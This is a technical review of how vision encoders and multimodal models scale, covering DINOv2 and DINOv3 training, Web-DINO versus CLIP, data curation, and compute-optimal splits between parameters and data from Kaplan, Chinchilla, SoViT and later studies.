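DINO trains two copies of an encoder, a student and a teacher. The student receives small crops of a photograph and has to reproduce the teacher's output for larger crops of the same photograph. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, also hides some patches from the student, which has to reproduce the teacher's vectors for them.

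In this kind of training, the loss is measured against a teacher's outputs, which change throughout training, whereas the right answer for a text token is fixed. The same loss in two runs may therefore refer to quite different targets. As a result, these encoders have no counterpart to the loss curves of Kaplan and colleagues for text, only curves of performance on chosen tests.

Early attempts to scale up learning from images alone gave mixed results. In 2021, Facebook trained SEER, a convolutional network, on about a billion unfiltered Instagram images. A 2022 version had 10 billion parameters, and Siméoni and colleagues mention it as a case where scale did not bring impressive performance.

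DINOv2, which had 1.1 billion parameters, has been described as the first model trained on images alone to match or beat open versions of CLIP on a range of tasks. It learned from only 142 million images, which its developers had selected carefully. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a breakdown of these images, in which 79 percent either came from ImageNet or were retrieved because they resembled ImageNet's. The developers also picked a million images to resemble ADE20K, a standard segmentation test, and another million to resemble a standard depth estimation test. DINOv2's good scores on those tests therefore reflect the choice of data as well as the method.

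Fan and colleagues tested whether image encoders trained without captions had lagged behind CLIP because they lacked language or because their datasets were smaller and different. They took 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a web collection built to reproduce CLIP's data, and used the DINOv2 method to train vision transformers of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the images alone. They called these models Web-DINO. They then trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same images with their captions. Every model saw each image once.

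They tested each encoder by freezing it, connecting it to the language model Llama 3 8B and training Llama to answer questions about images. They averaged the scores on 16 sets of questions. For Web-DINO they also measured ImageNet accuracy and segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a category. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, out of 100.

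| Parameters | Questions, CLIP | Questions, Web-DINO | ImageNet, Web-DINO | Segmentation, Web-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 84.7% | 46.6 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 85.2% | 50.6 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 85.7% | 50.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 85.8% | 49.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | 86.0% | 49.1 |

On the questions, Web-DINO gained about 1.7 points with each doubling of its parameters and had not levelled off at 7 billion. CLIP started higher but hardly improved with size. The masked autoencoder, a different method that reconstructs hidden patches, also improved steadily, from 49.2 points at 1 billion parameters to 51.5 at 5 billion, so the gains from size were not limited to DINOv2.

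Increasing Web-DINO's parameters sevenfold reduced its ImageNet error only from 15.3 to 14.0 percent. Its segmentation score peaked at 2 billion parameters, but its score on a more elaborate version of the test, which combines several image scales, rose with each increase in model size, from 51.0 to 54.7. Whether segmentation appears to improve with size therefore depends on the version of the test.

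Fan and colleagues used the same training recipe for every size, and one tuned for larger models might have done better, so CLIP's flat curve doesn't prove that captions stop being useful at 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO is also an inefficient replacement. After further training, its 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.2, roughly the same as SigLIP, a caption-trained encoder with about a sixteenth of the parameters, though SigLIP had seen more than five times as many images.

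Web-DINO's gains from size also depended on suitable data. When Fan and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs instead, the versions with 1, 2, 3 and 5 billion parameters all scored between 46.0 and 46.4 on the questions. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same limit on gains from size with text.

### Long training can damage fine detail

Fan and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO more training, up to four passes through the 2 billion images:

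| Images seen | Questions | ImageNet | Segmentation | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 53.9 | 86.0% | 49.1 | 0.380 |
| 4 billion | 54.4 | 86.3% | 47.4 | 0.416 |
| 8 billion | 55.2 | 86.5% | 42.1 | 0.491 |

The training improved answers and classification but made the encoder worse at segmentation and estimating distances. Its score on the more elaborate segmentation test also fell, though only from 54.7 to 52.6.

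Siméoni and colleagues found the same problem while developing DINOv3. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation declined after about 200,000 steps, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it eventually fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, the vector for a patch mostly resembled the vectors of related patches. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled the vectors of many unrelated patches. The vectors had become more like a summary of the whole picture, which is useful for naming the main object but not for finding its edges.

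Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a penalty to the loss:

‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S holds the patch vectors of the model being trained, and X_G holds the patch vectors of a copy saved early in training, when they were still sharp. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives a table of similarities between all pairs of patches. The penalty keeps the two tables alike but lets the vectors change.

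Siméoni and colleagues applied it only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. With the best version, the ADE20K score rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 0.2 points. The loss of detail therefore came from the training method, not from a limit on what a large model can learn from unlabelled images. For the same reason, a segmentation curve for Web-DINO can't show how images scale in general.

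The finished DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20K, against 49.5 for DINOv2 and 42.7 for SigLIP 2, which learned from captions. On ImageNet it reached 88.4 percent, slightly below SigLIP 2's 89.1. These scores don't yield a scaling law. DINOv3 has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2, but it also had more data, a different training schedule and the new penalty, and any of these could account for part of the improvement.

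### How much does the choice of images matter?

DINOv3 began with a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images. Siméoni and colleagues reduced it in two ways. Clustering grouped similar images and then drew from the groups more evenly, so that common subjects did not crowd out rare ones. Retrieval picked images that resembled those in chosen datasets. The final mixture combined both with existing public datasets, including ImageNet. They trained a model on each version for 200,000 steps:

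| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | iNaturalist (species) | Finding Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

At DINOv3's batch size of 4,096, each model processed about 0.8 billion images during training. The raw pool was about 20 times that size, so the model trained on it did not run out of new images. It did worse because too few of its images were useful for these tests.

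The benefit of curation ranges from 2.4 points on ImageNet to 22.6 on Paris landmarks. Raw data look almost as good as curated data if judged only on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison also favours the final mixture, because Siméoni and colleagues drew a tenth of its training batches from ImageNet.

For some image collections, training on a small random sample can work better than training on the full collection. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on random subsets of seven datasets, using iBOT, a method closely related to DINOv2. They fixed the total number of times images were shown, counting repeats, so a model with a smaller subset saw each image more often.

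The largest effect came from Maxar, a collection of 51 million satellite images. When training was limited to 200 million image showings, a model trained on a random 1.5 percent of the collection had an average classification accuracy of 92.2 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for one trained on the full set. The subset had fewer than a million images, so the model saw each one more than 250 times. Satellite collections contain many pictures of the same places, which may explain why removing most of the images didn't lower accuracy.

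ImageNet gave the opposite result. Cutting it in half lowered accuracy by 4.7 points with a budget of 100 million showings. With a budget of 20 million, however, half of ImageNet did slightly better than all of it, so a small pilot run could lead researchers to choose the wrong dataset for a large run.

These results conflict with the usual scaling laws for text. Barseghyan and colleagues adapted three formulas from language modelling, but none of them allows a smaller dataset to beat a larger one at the same model size and compute, so the team had to add a term that combines the number of unique images with the number of repeats. The new formula predicted the results of larger runs more accurately for the satellite images and first-person video, but not for every dataset. The team did not run the experiment on text, so a very repetitive text collection might behave the same way.

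### Captions, from 2 billion pairs to 100 billion

Captions are a kind of label that needs no extra annotation, but they often describe little of the picture. In the caption experiments by Henighan and colleagues, billion-parameter models extracted about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about a 32×32-pixel image from an average caption, less than the 14.9 bits a JFT label can carry. The figure may be higher for ordinary photographs, because larger images contain more for a caption to describe.

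CLIP's training loss is also hard to compare with a language model's, because matching an image to its caption gets harder as the batch gets larger. As with DINO, the evidence on scaling comes from other tasks.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models on up to 2 billion public image-caption pairs. They found power laws on several tasks, including classification without further training and finding the image that matches a caption. The laws also held for linear probes and for models fine-tuned on the target task. Captioned images resemble text in this respect.

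According to *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), Cherti and colleagues found that the training data significantly changed how the models scaled, even with the same architecture and training setup. A scaling exponent from one dataset of captioned images may therefore not apply to another.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, extended the range to 100 billion image-text pairs from Google's WebLI. Performance levelled off on many common tests that mostly reflect Western content, including COCO Captions, a test of matching photographs with descriptions. It improved more on tests of cultural diversity and in languages with little training data.

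Rare subjects may explain the difference. Suppose a local festival appears in one in every 100 million images. A collection of 10 billion images would contain about 100 pictures of it, and a collection of 100 billion would contain about 1,000. A common object such as a dog already appears millions of times in the smaller collection, so more examples add little. The flat curve on COCO Captions may therefore reflect the limits of the test, as Zhai and colleagues suspected of ImageNet.

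Filtering can produce a similar conflict between tests. Developers often use a CLIP model to remove images that match their captions poorly. Wang and colleagues found that this filtering may reduce a dataset's cultural diversity, even though it usually improves performance.

Work at Meta gives an idea of how much such choices can raise scores on a standard test. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept only English captions from Facebook and Instagram, then reduced the share of common subjects and increased that of rare ones. The rebalancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.4 to 72.7 percent. In a separate test, filtering out poor matches between image and caption, together with a small change to the loss, added 1.1 points. ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure how much the restriction to English reduced performance in other languages.

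Mishra and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy rose as they increased the number of unique examples from 1 billion to 5 billion without changing the number of training steps. So the levelling-off at 100 billion pairs does not mean that a few billion are enough. Where the gains end probably depends on the model and on how well its developers balanced the data.

### Is CLIP's advantage due to language or data?

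CLIP encoders have usually been trained on far more images than DINO encoders, so it is hard to tell whether their strengths come from captions. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images, for 20 passes each. They ran linear probes, then connected each encoder to a language model and tested how well the combined model answered questions about writing in images.

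| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Questions about text in images | 47.5% | 40.0% |

With equal data, the captions gave no advantage on ImageNet. OpenAI's own CLIP reaches 79.5 percent there, but it processed 12.8 billion images in training, 64 times as many as the versions in this experiment. This suggests CLIP's strength in general classification comes mostly from scale.

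Captions made a large difference for cars and birds. Web captions often name the exact model or species, which may be hard to learn from appearance alone. But DINO did slightly better on flowers, and the two encoders were nearly equal on most other kinds of questions about images.

CLIP's advantage in reading text is the result most likely to change with scale, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test, with 10 million images, was small. In Fan and colleagues' larger experiment, CLIP led Web-DINO by 13 points on questions about text and charts at 1 billion parameters, but by only 4 at 7 billion. With 8 billion images seen, Web-DINO's score rose from 31.4 to 39.4, which Fan and colleagues report closed the gap with CLIP.

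Changing which images the model trained on worked even better than adding more of them. Fan and colleagues used a small multimodal model to find the 1.3 percent of their images, about 26 million, that contained charts, tables or documents. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on only these, still showing it 2 billion images in total, counting repeats. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, compared with 36.1 for a CLIP model of the same size trained on the unfiltered images. Its average over all the questions rose by 2.9 points, almost as much as it gained from being scaled up to 7 billion parameters on the unfiltered images. However, questions about text and charts make up a quarter of that average, and the score on general questions fell by 2.1 points.

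## With more compute, should the model grow or see more data?

A developer with ten times as much training compute can build a larger model, train it on more data, or do some of each. For text, the usual advice since 2022 has been to increase both by the same factor, a little over three. For image encoders, the most thorough study found that the best split was about 2.5 times as many parameters and four times as many images seen. It is uncertain how much the two fields differ, because estimates for text alone range from 2.6 to 5.4 times as many parameters, depending on model design and measurement method.

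### Finding the best split

Under the 6ND rule, a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP can train a model with 250 million parameters on 80 billion tokens, one with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, or one with 4 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens. The smallest model has too few parameters to make good use of its data, and the largest is trained on too little data, so the lowest loss lies somewhere in between.

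To find it, researchers fix the budget, train models of several sizes and give each one as many tokens as the budget allows. On a chart of final loss against the logarithm of model size, the results form a valley, and a parabola through the points gives the best size. This is the IsoFLOP method. Researchers repeat it at larger budgets and fit two power laws to the best sizes and the matching amounts of data:

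N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

Here C is the training compute. Because C is proportional to N times D, a and b add up to 1. If a is 0.5, then with ten times the compute, the parameters and the data should each grow by a factor of 3.2. With a larger a, more of the added compute should go to model size and less to data.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes such allocation exponents from loss exponents, which describe how fast the loss falls. A formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, connects the two:

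L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As in Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula, E is the floor, and α and β are the exponents for parameters and data. At the best split, moving a little compute from data to parameters leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. So as the budget grows, N^α and D^β must rise in proportion. Since N times D is proportional to C, this gives a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β).

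Only the ratio of α to β affects the split. If loss fell twice as fast on images as on text, both with more parameters and with more data, the best split of compute would be the same. A developer therefore can't work out how large the model should be just from the fact that the loss exponents differ between images and text.

### Why the answer for text changed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best parameter count grows as compute to the power of 0.73, so ten times the compute calls for 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. They recommended training very large models and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Developers later trained models much larger than GPT-3 on the same amount of data, about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion.

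Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated a in three ways. The IsoFLOP method, with nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, gave 0.49. A second method, which tracks every model's loss during training and takes the lowest loss at each level of compute (the envelope), gave 0.50. Fitting the formula above gave 0.46. All three estimates imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

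They tested this with Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, for which they estimated that the best model would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They built Chinchilla at the top of that range. It predicted every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts, better than Gopher did, and scored 67.6 percent on the exam-style test MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Chinchilla saw more than four times as much text, so some of its advantage on the Pile could come from passages that also appeared in its training data. Such overlap is less of a concern for MMLU. The comparison is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but two runs at one budget can't determine an exponent.

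Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. The first was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and measured loss along the way. Loss midway through a long schedule is higher than it would be after a shorter run whose learning rate had fallen by the end, so these measurements understate how well a model can do with fewer tokens. The second reason was that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size grows slightly faster at the low compute budgets suited to such models than at high ones.

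Later work traced most of the disagreement to other choices. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it one step at a time:

| Setup, with each change added to the last | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | about 0.88 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.70 |
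| Correct the length of the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Tune the optimiser's settings | 0.52 |

The sequence starts at 0.88 because that was Kaplan's figure for the compute the runs actually used. The better-known 0.73 is for the compute they would have needed with a smaller, more efficient batch size.

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At a small budget, a relatively large model trains on few tokens, many of them during the warm-up, so it performs worse than it could. This makes the estimated best size too low at small budgets, and the line from small budgets to large ones too steep. The last correction brought the exponent a to 0.52 without lowering the learning rate at the end of training, so the schedule problem that Hoffmann and colleagues stressed was probably not the main cause.

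Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to Kaplan leaving the embedding tables out of N while studying small models. In a model with 8 layers and a width of 512, the layers have 25 million parameters by the 12w² formula, and an embedding table for 50,257 tokens adds another 26 million. In GPT-3, the embedding table accounts for less than half a percent of the parameters. Between the two models, the parameters in the layers grow about 6,900-fold but the total grows only 3,400-fold, so leaving out the embedding table makes models appear to grow twice as fast as they do. The results of Porian and colleagues support this explanation in part, since counting the final layer accounts for half of the drop in their results table.

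An exponent a of about 0.5 is therefore well supported for dense models trained on text, though it may be slightly too high for the largest budgets because Hoffmann and colleagues saw a bend in their results. Henighan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.7 for images, video and text, but they worked around the same time as Kaplan and used similar methods, so their estimate may be too high for the same reasons as Kaplan's.

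### Image encoders trained on labels

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked how large an image encoder should be and what shape it should have. They varied its depth (the number of layers), its width (the length of the vectors) and its feed-forward size (the length to which the feed-forward network widens each vector).

A language model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, has little effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Shape matters more for a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet. The difference may partly come from comparing loss with accuracy, since Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite work in which shape also affects how language models perform on other tasks.

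For each dimension x and amount of compute t, they fitted the formula

error = A·x^(−p) + (B·x^q + F)·t^(−c) + ε

The first term falls as the model gets larger. The second falls with more compute but rises with x, because a larger model uses more compute per image and so trains on fewer images for the same compute. The error cannot fall below the constant ε. At a fixed t, the error is lowest where pA·x^(−p) equals qB·x^q·t^(−c), so the best x grows as t^s, with s = c/(p + q).

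"Getting ViT in Shape" varied one dimension at a time, because trying every combination of depth, width and feed-forward size would have taken too many runs. It started from a large design with 40 layers, a width of 1,968 and a feed-forward size of 6,144, then shrank each dimension in turn while keeping the other two large enough not to limit the model. These runs gave the exponents for how fast each dimension should grow with compute. A search among small models, each trained on 600 million images, then gave a starting point with 10 layers, a width of 608 and a feed-forward size of 928. The whole procedure took 115 runs. All the models were trained on labelled images from JFT-3B and compared by their 10-shot error on ImageNet.

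The best feed-forward size grew as the 0.6 power of compute, the best depth as the 0.45 power and the best width as the 0.22 power. These exponents apply when only one dimension changes. To scale all three together, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues divided each increase in compute equally among them, so each exponent is in effect a third as large:

| Ten times the compute | Growth |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward size | 1.58× |
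| Depth | 1.41× |
| Width | 1.18× |
| Attention parameters (depth × width²) | 1.98× |
| Feed-forward parameters (depth × width × feed-forward size) | 2.65× |

Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks, so the total grows roughly 2.5 times, the figure that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report. The base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is 0.40, so a is about 0.40 and b is about 0.60.

The equal division was the simplest choice, and they acknowledge that a better one may exist. Putting all the extra compute into depth would multiply the parameters by 2.8, giving a = 0.45. Putting it all into width would multiply them by about 2, giving a of about 0.3. The 0.40 is therefore less precise than it appears. But all three values are below 0.5, so the preference for data doesn't depend on how the compute is divided between depth and width.

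"Getting ViT in Shape" used a scaling law to design a model for the compute that Google had spent on ViT-g. The resulting model, SoViT-400m, has 428 million parameters, less than half as many as ViT-g, and processed 2.5 times as many images during training.

| Test | ViT-g | SoViT-400m |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, after further training | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, 10-shot | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet, without further training on it | 82.4% | 82.2% |
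| Questions about images (VQAv2) | 68.8% | 67.7% |
| Questions about images (GQA) | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| Segmentation score (out of 100) | 44.8 | 43.7 |

The smaller model is as good at classification and takes less than half as much compute to run. It is slightly behind on both sets of questions and on segmentation, where it barely beats the even smaller ViT-L, which scored 43.5. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that segmentation may need a different shape. When they repeated the analysis with captions and questions instead of ImageNet, the exponents were nearly the same (0.62, 0.49 and 0.25), although the best small model had a different shape.

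Some of SoViT's success comes from its shape, so its match with ViT-g doesn't by itself show that ViT-g had too many parameters. In a smaller test with the compute budget of ViT-B/14, the new design raised 10-shot accuracy from 76.6 to 78.5 percent. A model with the new size but the old shape scored between the two.

The law also implies that ViT-22B was far too large for its compute budget, at least for classification. ViT-22B used about 15 times as much compute as SoViT-400m. With an exponent of 0.40, the best use of that compute would be a model with about 1.3 billion parameters and 200 billion images seen, whereas ViT-22B had 21.7 billion parameters and saw 11.6 billion images. But the law assumes an unlimited supply of new images. Google would have needed about 50 passes through its 4 billion photographs to reach 200 billion, and the law doesn't predict how much a model still learns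 from the fiftieth pass.

### Text and images in the same model

SoViT and Chinchilla came from different research projects, so the differences between their results may not come only from the difference between images and text. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Language Modeling* by measuring scaling for both in one model, trained from scratch on text and images together.

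The model learned text by predicting the next token, and images by a form of diffusion, the method behind most image generators. SigLIP 2, a pretrained encoder whose parameters stayed frozen, first turned each picture into vectors. The vectors v were then mixed with random noise n to get (1 − t)n + tv, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The model had to predict v − n, the direction from the noise to the picture, and its loss was the squared error.

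Tong and colleagues applied the IsoFLOP method twice to these models, once with the loss on unseen web text and once with the loss on unseen images:

| Design | Language, a | Language, b | Vision, a | Vision, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The dense result for language is close to Hoffmann's. The dense result for vision is close to SoViT's 0.40, even though SoViT was trained to recognise labelled objects and the other model was trained to generate image features. That agreement is the best reason to think that a larger share of extra compute should go to data for images than for text.

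In the mixture-of-experts models, each token used one-sixteenth of the experts. The best use of extra compute shifted towards more data for language but barely changed for vision. This may be because text needs a lot of capacity, which the inactive experts supply without adding to the compute per token. In a related experiment, a model with 13.5 billion total parameters ended up with more experts for text than for images, although its training encouraged even use of the experts.

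Tong and colleagues conclude that the amount of image data needed, relative to text, grows as N^0.57. Since N ∝ C^a, compute grows as C ∝ N^(1/a), and substituting this into D ∝ C^b gives D ∝ N^(b/a). The exponent b/a is 0.53/0.47 ≈ 1.13 for language and 0.63/0.37 ≈ 1.70 for vision, so the ratio of image data to text data grows as N^(1.70 − 1.13), or N^0.57.

Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters then requires about 2,500 times as much text but about 126,000 times as much image data. The ratio of image data to text grows 14-fold by 100 billion parameters and 51-fold (1,000^0.57) by 1 trillion. These factors multiply whatever ratio was best at 1 billion parameters, so the largest model doesn't necessarily need 51 image tokens for every text token.

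The factor of 51 applies to a single dense model, which must be the same size for both tasks. Its developer would have to train too little on images or too much on text. For two separate models with equal compute, the ratio of image data to text grows only as C^(0.63 − 0.53), or C^0.10. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by 1.6, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by 4. The factor of 51 is larger because a trillion-parameter model trained on the best amount of image data uses far more compute than one trained on the best amount of text. With a mixture-of-experts design, the same derivation gives N^0.34, so the factor for a trillion active parameters drops from 51 to about 10.

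Small errors in the exponents also change the factor a great deal. The ratio would rise 13-fold if a for vision were 0.40 instead of 0.37, and about 280-fold if it were 0.34. An error of 0.03 would not be surprising, since the 80 percent interval for Hoffmann's IsoFLOP estimate runs from 0.46 to 0.53.

The experiments also stopped well short of a trillion parameters. Tong and colleagues compared their models at budgets of up to about 10²¹ FLOP, for which Hoffmann's law recommends a language model of about 3 billion parameters, less than 1/300 of a trillion.

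The exponents describe learning to predict the features of SigLIP 2, which had already learned to recognise objects from captioned images before the experiment began. They don't describe learning to see from raw pixels. The diffusion loss may also be a poor guide to recognition, as pixel-prediction loss was for Henighan and colleagues' image models, which kept getting better at classification after that loss had almost flattened.

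### Other multimodal models give other answers

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), published seven months after the work of Tong and colleagues, contradicts their result for vision. It reports an α of 0.50 and a β of 0.51 for images, which gives an a of 0.50. The vision loss fell faster than the losses for text and audio, but it fell about equally fast with parameters and with data, so the two should grow at about the same rate. Text was similar, but audio had an a of 0.62. These models also used a mixture-of-experts design, for which Tong and colleagues found a vision exponent of 0.36, so the design doesn't explain the conflict. The two projects differ in their data and fitting methods, and we can't tell which difference is responsible.

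Shukor and colleagues (2025) earlier studied native multimodal models, which learn from text and images together from the start. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* lists their exponents as 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for data. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding for mixture-of-experts versions as favouring more training tokens over more active parameters. Tong and colleagues saw the same shift for language when they moved to mixture-of-experts. But Shukor's models produced only text, and the analysis used one combined loss, so it can't separate the requirements for images from those for text.

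Two papers by one team at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong give much higher exponents. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed image patches directly into mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, without a separate encoder. The exponent for text was about 0.65. For text that accompanies images, it fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the ratio of image-text tokens to plain-text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3. So the best model size for a given amount of compute can depend on the mixture of training data.

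*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training with every image replaced by meaningless padding. The exponent for plain text was 0.649 with the images and 0.645 without them. Switching from the IsoFLOP method to the envelope lowered it from 0.649 to 0.578 on the same training runs. The choice of estimator therefore changed the exponent far more than the images did, and by as much as the difference between SoViT's 0.40 and Tong's 0.47 for language.

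The padding experiment also shows that the exponents for image-text data are weak evidence about vision. The loss covers only text tokens, and removing the images raised it by 3.4 percent at the smallest budget and 8.1 percent at the largest. The images became more useful with scale, but most of the loss still came from text that the model could predict about as well without them.

The high text exponent may be due to a long warm-up, a cause that Porian and colleagues had already identified. The July paper used a warm-up of 2,000 steps with about 8.4 million tokens each, or 17 billion tokens in all. Under Hoffmann's law, a 1-billion-parameter model needs only 20 billion tokens for its entire training run. As in Kaplan's experiments, a long warm-up would penalise larger models at small budgets and raise a. Wu and colleagues did not report a run with a shorter warm-up, so this explanation remains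 a guess.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found lower values for text with models of similar size. They compared mixture-of-experts models that take image patches directly with ones that use a SigLIP 2 encoder of about 400 million parameters, and measured size in operations per token, not parameters. As in Wu's experiments, the loss covered only text tokens.

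| Loss measured | With an encoder, a | Without an encoder, a |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| Text that accompanies images | 0.464 | 0.570 |
| The same, counting the encoder's compute | 0.273 | 0.570 |

Chen and colleagues also used the envelope method for every row except the last, and it changed these figures by no more than 0.013. So the choice of estimator doesn't always matter as much as it did for Wu and colleagues.

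Without an encoder, the language model has to learn to process images itself, which probably explains why it benefits more from extra size. The lowest figure, 0.273, is low because it counts the encoder, which stays the same size, along with the language model. If the encoder uses 4 units of compute per token and the language model uses 1, growing the language model tenfold raises the total from 5 to 14, less than threefold. As the language model grows, the encoder's share shrinks and the exponent should return towards 0.464. Developers may also want to enlarge the encoder, since Chen and colleagues describe *NaViL* as finding that the best sizes of the two parts are linked.

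At a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss on image-text data. Their loss fell faster as compute grew, though, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP (80 percent interval 4 × 10²¹ to 10²²), six times the largest budget tested. Chen and colleagues checked their fits by predicting results at 2.5 times the compute used for fitting, and the errors were at most about 2 percent. The curves cross early for images of science and mathematics problems, which contain mostly text and symbols, and much later for captions and for reading text in photographs. A pretrained encoder may therefore remain useful at larger compute budgets for tasks that depend more on visual detail.

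### Dividing a hundredfold increase

The table shows how much parameters and data should grow under each law when compute grows 100 times. Parameters grow by a factor of 100^a and data by a factor of 100^(1−a).

| Source | Loss or error measured on | a | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | text | 0.73 | 29× | 3.5× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | text | 0.50 | 10× | 10× |
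| Wu and colleagues (July 2026) | text | 0.65 | 20× | 5× |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | text | 0.47 | 8.7× | 11× |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | text | 0.41 | 6.6× | 15× |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | labelled images | 0.40 | 6.3× | 16× |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | image features | 0.37 | 5.5× | 18× |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | image features | 0.36 | 5.2× | 19× |
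| *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* | images | 0.50 | 10× | 10× |

If the compute budget for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens grew from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's law would give 29 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens. Hoffmann's would give 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and SoViT's 6.3 billion parameters and about 320 billion tokens. The common starting point is only for illustration, since the best model size at a given budget also differs between tasks. For the image encoder, the extra tokens would come from more images or more passes through the same ones. Raising the resolution would also use more compute, but SoViT's law does not cover that because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues kept the number of patches fixed.

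The two Kaplan-style exponents for text, 0.73 and 0.65, are probably due in large part to the training setup. Excluding those two, the text exponents range from 0.41 to 0.50 and the image exponents from 0.36 to 0.50. In the one study that measured text and image exponents in the same models and found a difference, the gap is 0.10 for dense models and 0.05 for mixture-of-experts models.

Even a gap of 0.10 between the exponents explains little of why vision transformers are so much smaller than language models. If a language model and an image encoder started at the same size and both received a million times as much compute, exponents of 0.50 and 0.40 would leave the language model four times as large as the encoder. At the end of 2022, PaLM had 138 times as many parameters as ViT-e. Most of that difference must come from how much compute developers chose to use for image encoders and what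 they gained by making them larger.

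## What did greater size buy vision transformers, and why have they stayed smaller?

Scaling vision transformers from 3.9 billion parameters (ViT-e) to 21.7 billion (ViT-22B) made them better at recognising objects in unusual settings, estimating distances and classifying videos, but hardly changed their ImageNet score. Experiments directly support two explanations for why encoders have stayed small. Smaller encoders can do almost as well if they process more patches or learn from a large teacher, and enlarging the language part of a multimodal model improves results more reliably than enlarging the encoder. Unstable training was also an obstacle until 2023, when Google published a fix. Weak commercial demand is another plausible explanation, but no study has tested it.

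### Getting past 8 billion parameters

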